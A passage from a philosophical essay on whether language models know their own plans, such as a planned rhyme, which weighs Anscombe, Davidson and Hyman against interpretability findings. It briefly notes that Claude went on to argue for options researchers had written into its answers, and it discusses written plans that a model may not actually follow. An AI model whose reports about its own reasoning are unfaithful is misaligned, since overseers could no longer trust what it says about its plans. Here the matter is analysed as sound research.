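In *Knowing Achievements*, Stathopoulos thinks that the example works only because making ten copies is an achievement, like winning a race. You can't truly be winning unless you go on to win, so you would have to know the future to know that you are winning. Pushing a pram or begging for a later deadline isn't like that, and it is hard to imagine someone doing either intentionally without knowing it. Stathopoulos suggests that achievements may never be intentional. A runner intentionally runs as fast as she can, and may win as a result.

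This distinction helps with a planned rhyme. "The line will end on 'fight'" is a claim about an achievement, and the random choice of tokens could make it false. "I am heading for 'fight'" can be true halfway through a line that ends some other way. Only the second is knowledge of a plan. Ozaltun would resist taking this further, because on her reading of Anscombe, practical knowledge is knowledge of what actually happens. A model that had planned "fight" but whose words were heading elsewhere would not have practical knowledge.

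Other philosophers sympathetic to Anscombe have weakened her claim. Kieran Setiya replaced knowledge with belief, but the copier doesn't believe he is succeeding either. Setiya has also argued that agents need to know only their *basic* actions, the ones they don't do by doing something else. Davidson himself accepted that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description, such as "writing heavily on this pad".

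These weaker claims may well be true of people, but they don't imply that an agent knows its plan. A model's nearest equivalent to a basic action is writing the next token, and it could know that it was writing "Prepared" without knowing anything about the rhyme. It could also satisfy Davidson's condition by knowing only that it was writing a couplet.

John Schwenkler keeps more of the original idea, holding that people *normally* know what they are intentionally doing. He imagines a man pumping water into one of many cisterns, some of which the man knows to be broken. The man's cistern happens to be sound, so he is filling it, and he is in full control of what he does, but he can say only that he thinks he is filling it. Schwenkler accepts that this man acts intentionally without knowing. By Schwenkler's standard, a model that usually knew its plan could sometimes fail to know it and still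 be a planner of the ordinary kind.

If Anscombe is right, showing that a model intentionally leads up to its rhyme is enough to show that it knows it is doing so. If Davidson is right, we would need separate evidence that it knows.

### Four cases

The table applies each view to four states. The last column applies the demanding standard, which requires the plan to be usable for reporting, unrelated reasoning and correction.

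| State | Causal role | Hyman | Anscombe | Full availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme information that is present but unused | No | Not shown | No | Not shown |
| A character count that drives line breaks | Yes, tacitly | Not during ordinary writing | No | Not during ordinary writing |
| A planned rhyme in the J-space | Yes | Probably | Undecided | Likely but untested |
| A plan written in visible reasoning | Yes, if the line depends on it | Yes | Yes, if the model holds the line to it | Yes |

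*Unused rhyme information.* A probe can read the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B, but replacing that vector hardly affects the rhyme. Ma and Rui would therefore call the vector a "planning-compatible representation" but not a "causally active planning site". On the causal account, the model doesn't know its rhyme by having this state, because the state has so little effect on the rhyme.

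Surprisingly, the answer is less definite on the more demanding accounts. Most of what people know has no effect on what they are doing at any given moment. Kate knew the date even though it had no effect on anything until the last question. On Hyman's account, knowledge depends on whether the information *could* guide the model, and an experiment that measures only the rhyme can't settle that. The model might be able to use the vector to answer a question about the poem. Nobody has shown that it can, so we have no grounds for crediting it with knowledge, but concluding that it lacks knowledge would require different evidence. On Anscombe's account, the question doesn't arise, because a state that doesn't influence the line can't be what the model intends for it.

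Claude breaks lines at about the right width, so it must track their character count. The count is not strictly a plan, because the line break is the next token. If a single mechanism tracks the count for many kinds of text, Claude has tacit knowledge of it by Davies's standard. But while Claude is only continuing the text, there is no sign that the count can be its reason for anything else, so on Hyman's account it doesn't yet know how long the line is.

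On Anscombe's account, an action can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone writing by hand intentionally moves to a new line when she nears the edge of the paper. If that happens to be after the forty-sixth letter, she doesn't intentionally move after the forty-sixth letter, and if we asked why she chose that one, she would say she hadn't been aware of it. Claude may likewise break the line intentionally under the description "keeping to the width of the text" but not under "after 46 characters". The count would then be part of the skill it uses to keep to that width.

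In the soldier couplet, the state for the planned rhyme, "fight", shaped both the ending and the word before it, so it passes the causal test. Hyman's account would probably count it as knowledge too. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that another content of the J-space, "France", can lead to a capital, a language or a continent, depending on the question, which is how reasons behave. This is only probable for the rhyme because the researchers didn't test one with different questions, and swaps of number words worked poorly. Belonging to the J-space is therefore evidence that a state is widely usable, but doesn't guarantee it.

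Anscombe's verdict depends on whether the model represents "fight" as the end of its line, which a J-lens reading can't show. I might have the word in mind all morning because I heard it on the radio. If it then ends up in a poem I am writing, I didn't intend it, although it was available to me and caused what I wrote.

*The written plan.* Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes, "I'll end the second line on 'fight' and lead up to it with 'coming'", and then produces the line. Because the plan is in the text, the model can quote it, reason from it, or replace it. Of the four cases, this one most clearly meets the standard of availability.

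The written plan less clearly meets the standard of causal role. The model might have settled on "fight" before it wrote anything, in which case it would have ended the line on "fight" even without the written plan. Researchers could check this by changing "fight" to "light" in the written plan. If the line still ends on "fight", the model isn't following the written plan. It would then know what it had written but be wrong about what it was going to do.

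The written plan is also awkward for Anscombe's account, because the model reads it as it would read anyone's text. A user could have inserted it, and in experiments on preferences, Claude went on to argue for options that researchers had written into its answers. Someone who learned what she was doing only by reading her own diary wouldn't have practical knowledge of it. But a shopper also reads his list, and he isn't merely observing his own intentions, because he corrects the basket to match the list. The same test should apply to the model. If its line drifts away from "fight" and it rewrites the line to restore that ending, the written plan is working as an intention. If it instead changes its description of the plan to fit the line, the plan is working as a record, like the notes of a detective following the shopper.

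### Does knowledge come in degrees?

The verdicts change gradually from the first case to the last, so one might say that the model knows its plan to a greater or lesser extent, depending on how many things it can do with the information. We then wouldn't have to decide whether the character count qualifies as knowledge. Stich's account is compatible with this view, and Hyman's may even support it, because abilities come in degrees. Campbell, for example, mentions that she can speak basic French, which is somewhere between complete ignorance and fluency.

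An opponent could object that this only relabels the dispute. One side said that Claude doesn't know the length of its line, and the other said that it knows the length tacitly. If both now say that Claude knows the length to a low degree, they have stopped arguing without learning anything, because they agreed from the start about what the count does.

The graded view can answer part of this. It rules out a single hidden fact, beyond what the state can do, that would show which side was right. It also implies that researchers should measure how widely a state is usable and not stop after finding one effect or one failure, since a successful probe or a failed report would each be a partial result.

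A more serious weakness is that availability doesn't seem to form a single scale. If it did, any state that passed a harder test would also pass the easier ones. But one model might name its planned rhyme and be unable to avoid it, while another reliably avoided a forbidden rhyme without being able to name it. Neither model clearly knows more, and to rank them we would have to decide whether reporting a plan or correcting it counts for more, which returns us to the original disagreement about what knowledge is for.

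The word "know" doesn't fit a scale very well either. We say that someone knows Paris slightly or knows a little French, but it is odd to say that she slightly knows that Elizabeth died in 1603. Knowledge of a fact usually varies in how sure we are of it and how quickly it comes to mind.

So it seems better to keep the grades as a description of the state and to say in each case which uses we have found. "Claude can report this plan but can't drop it" is more informative than "Claude knows this plan to degree two", and people on both sides can accept it. They will still disagree about whether to add "and so it knows its plan". That disagreement matters when we have to act on the answer, because relying on a model's reports about its plan depends on its ability to report, whereas its ability to correct the plan matters more if we want it to abandon a bad one by itself.

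### Is it enough to be available on demand?

The character count enters the J-space only when a question calls for it. If knowledge is an ability, that might be enough for the model to know the count, since people keep their abilities while they aren't using them. A woman who speaks French can still speak it while she is silent. But someone who would speak French after taking lessons can't speak it yet, and we have to decide whether the model is more like her or the French speaker.

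The driver could find out how many windows her sister's house had by picturing it and counting them. Until she did, the fact that it had eight couldn't be her reason for doing anything, such as buying eight blinds. Kate's case is different because she had already learned the date and only had to recall it.

In the experiments on line length, the question came before the passage, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model would have known it without the warning. The same would be true of the driver if we told her on her way to the house that we would ask about the windows.

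An unexpected question is a fairer test, but the answer must still draw on the state that was already guiding the line. If it does, and the model needed no warning, then its plan was available on demand in the same sense as Kate's date. In that case, it would be unreasonable to deny that the model knew its plan merely because nobody had asked. If Radford is right, Jean knows his dates even though he also needs prompting.

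A plan also has a time limit. If Kate recalls the date an hour after the test, we would still say that she knew it, but a plan to end on "fight" is useful for only about six words. If a model needs most of the line to turn its planning state into something it can report or reject, the line will be over before it can change the ending. It could then report accurately what it had been planning without ever having been able to change it.
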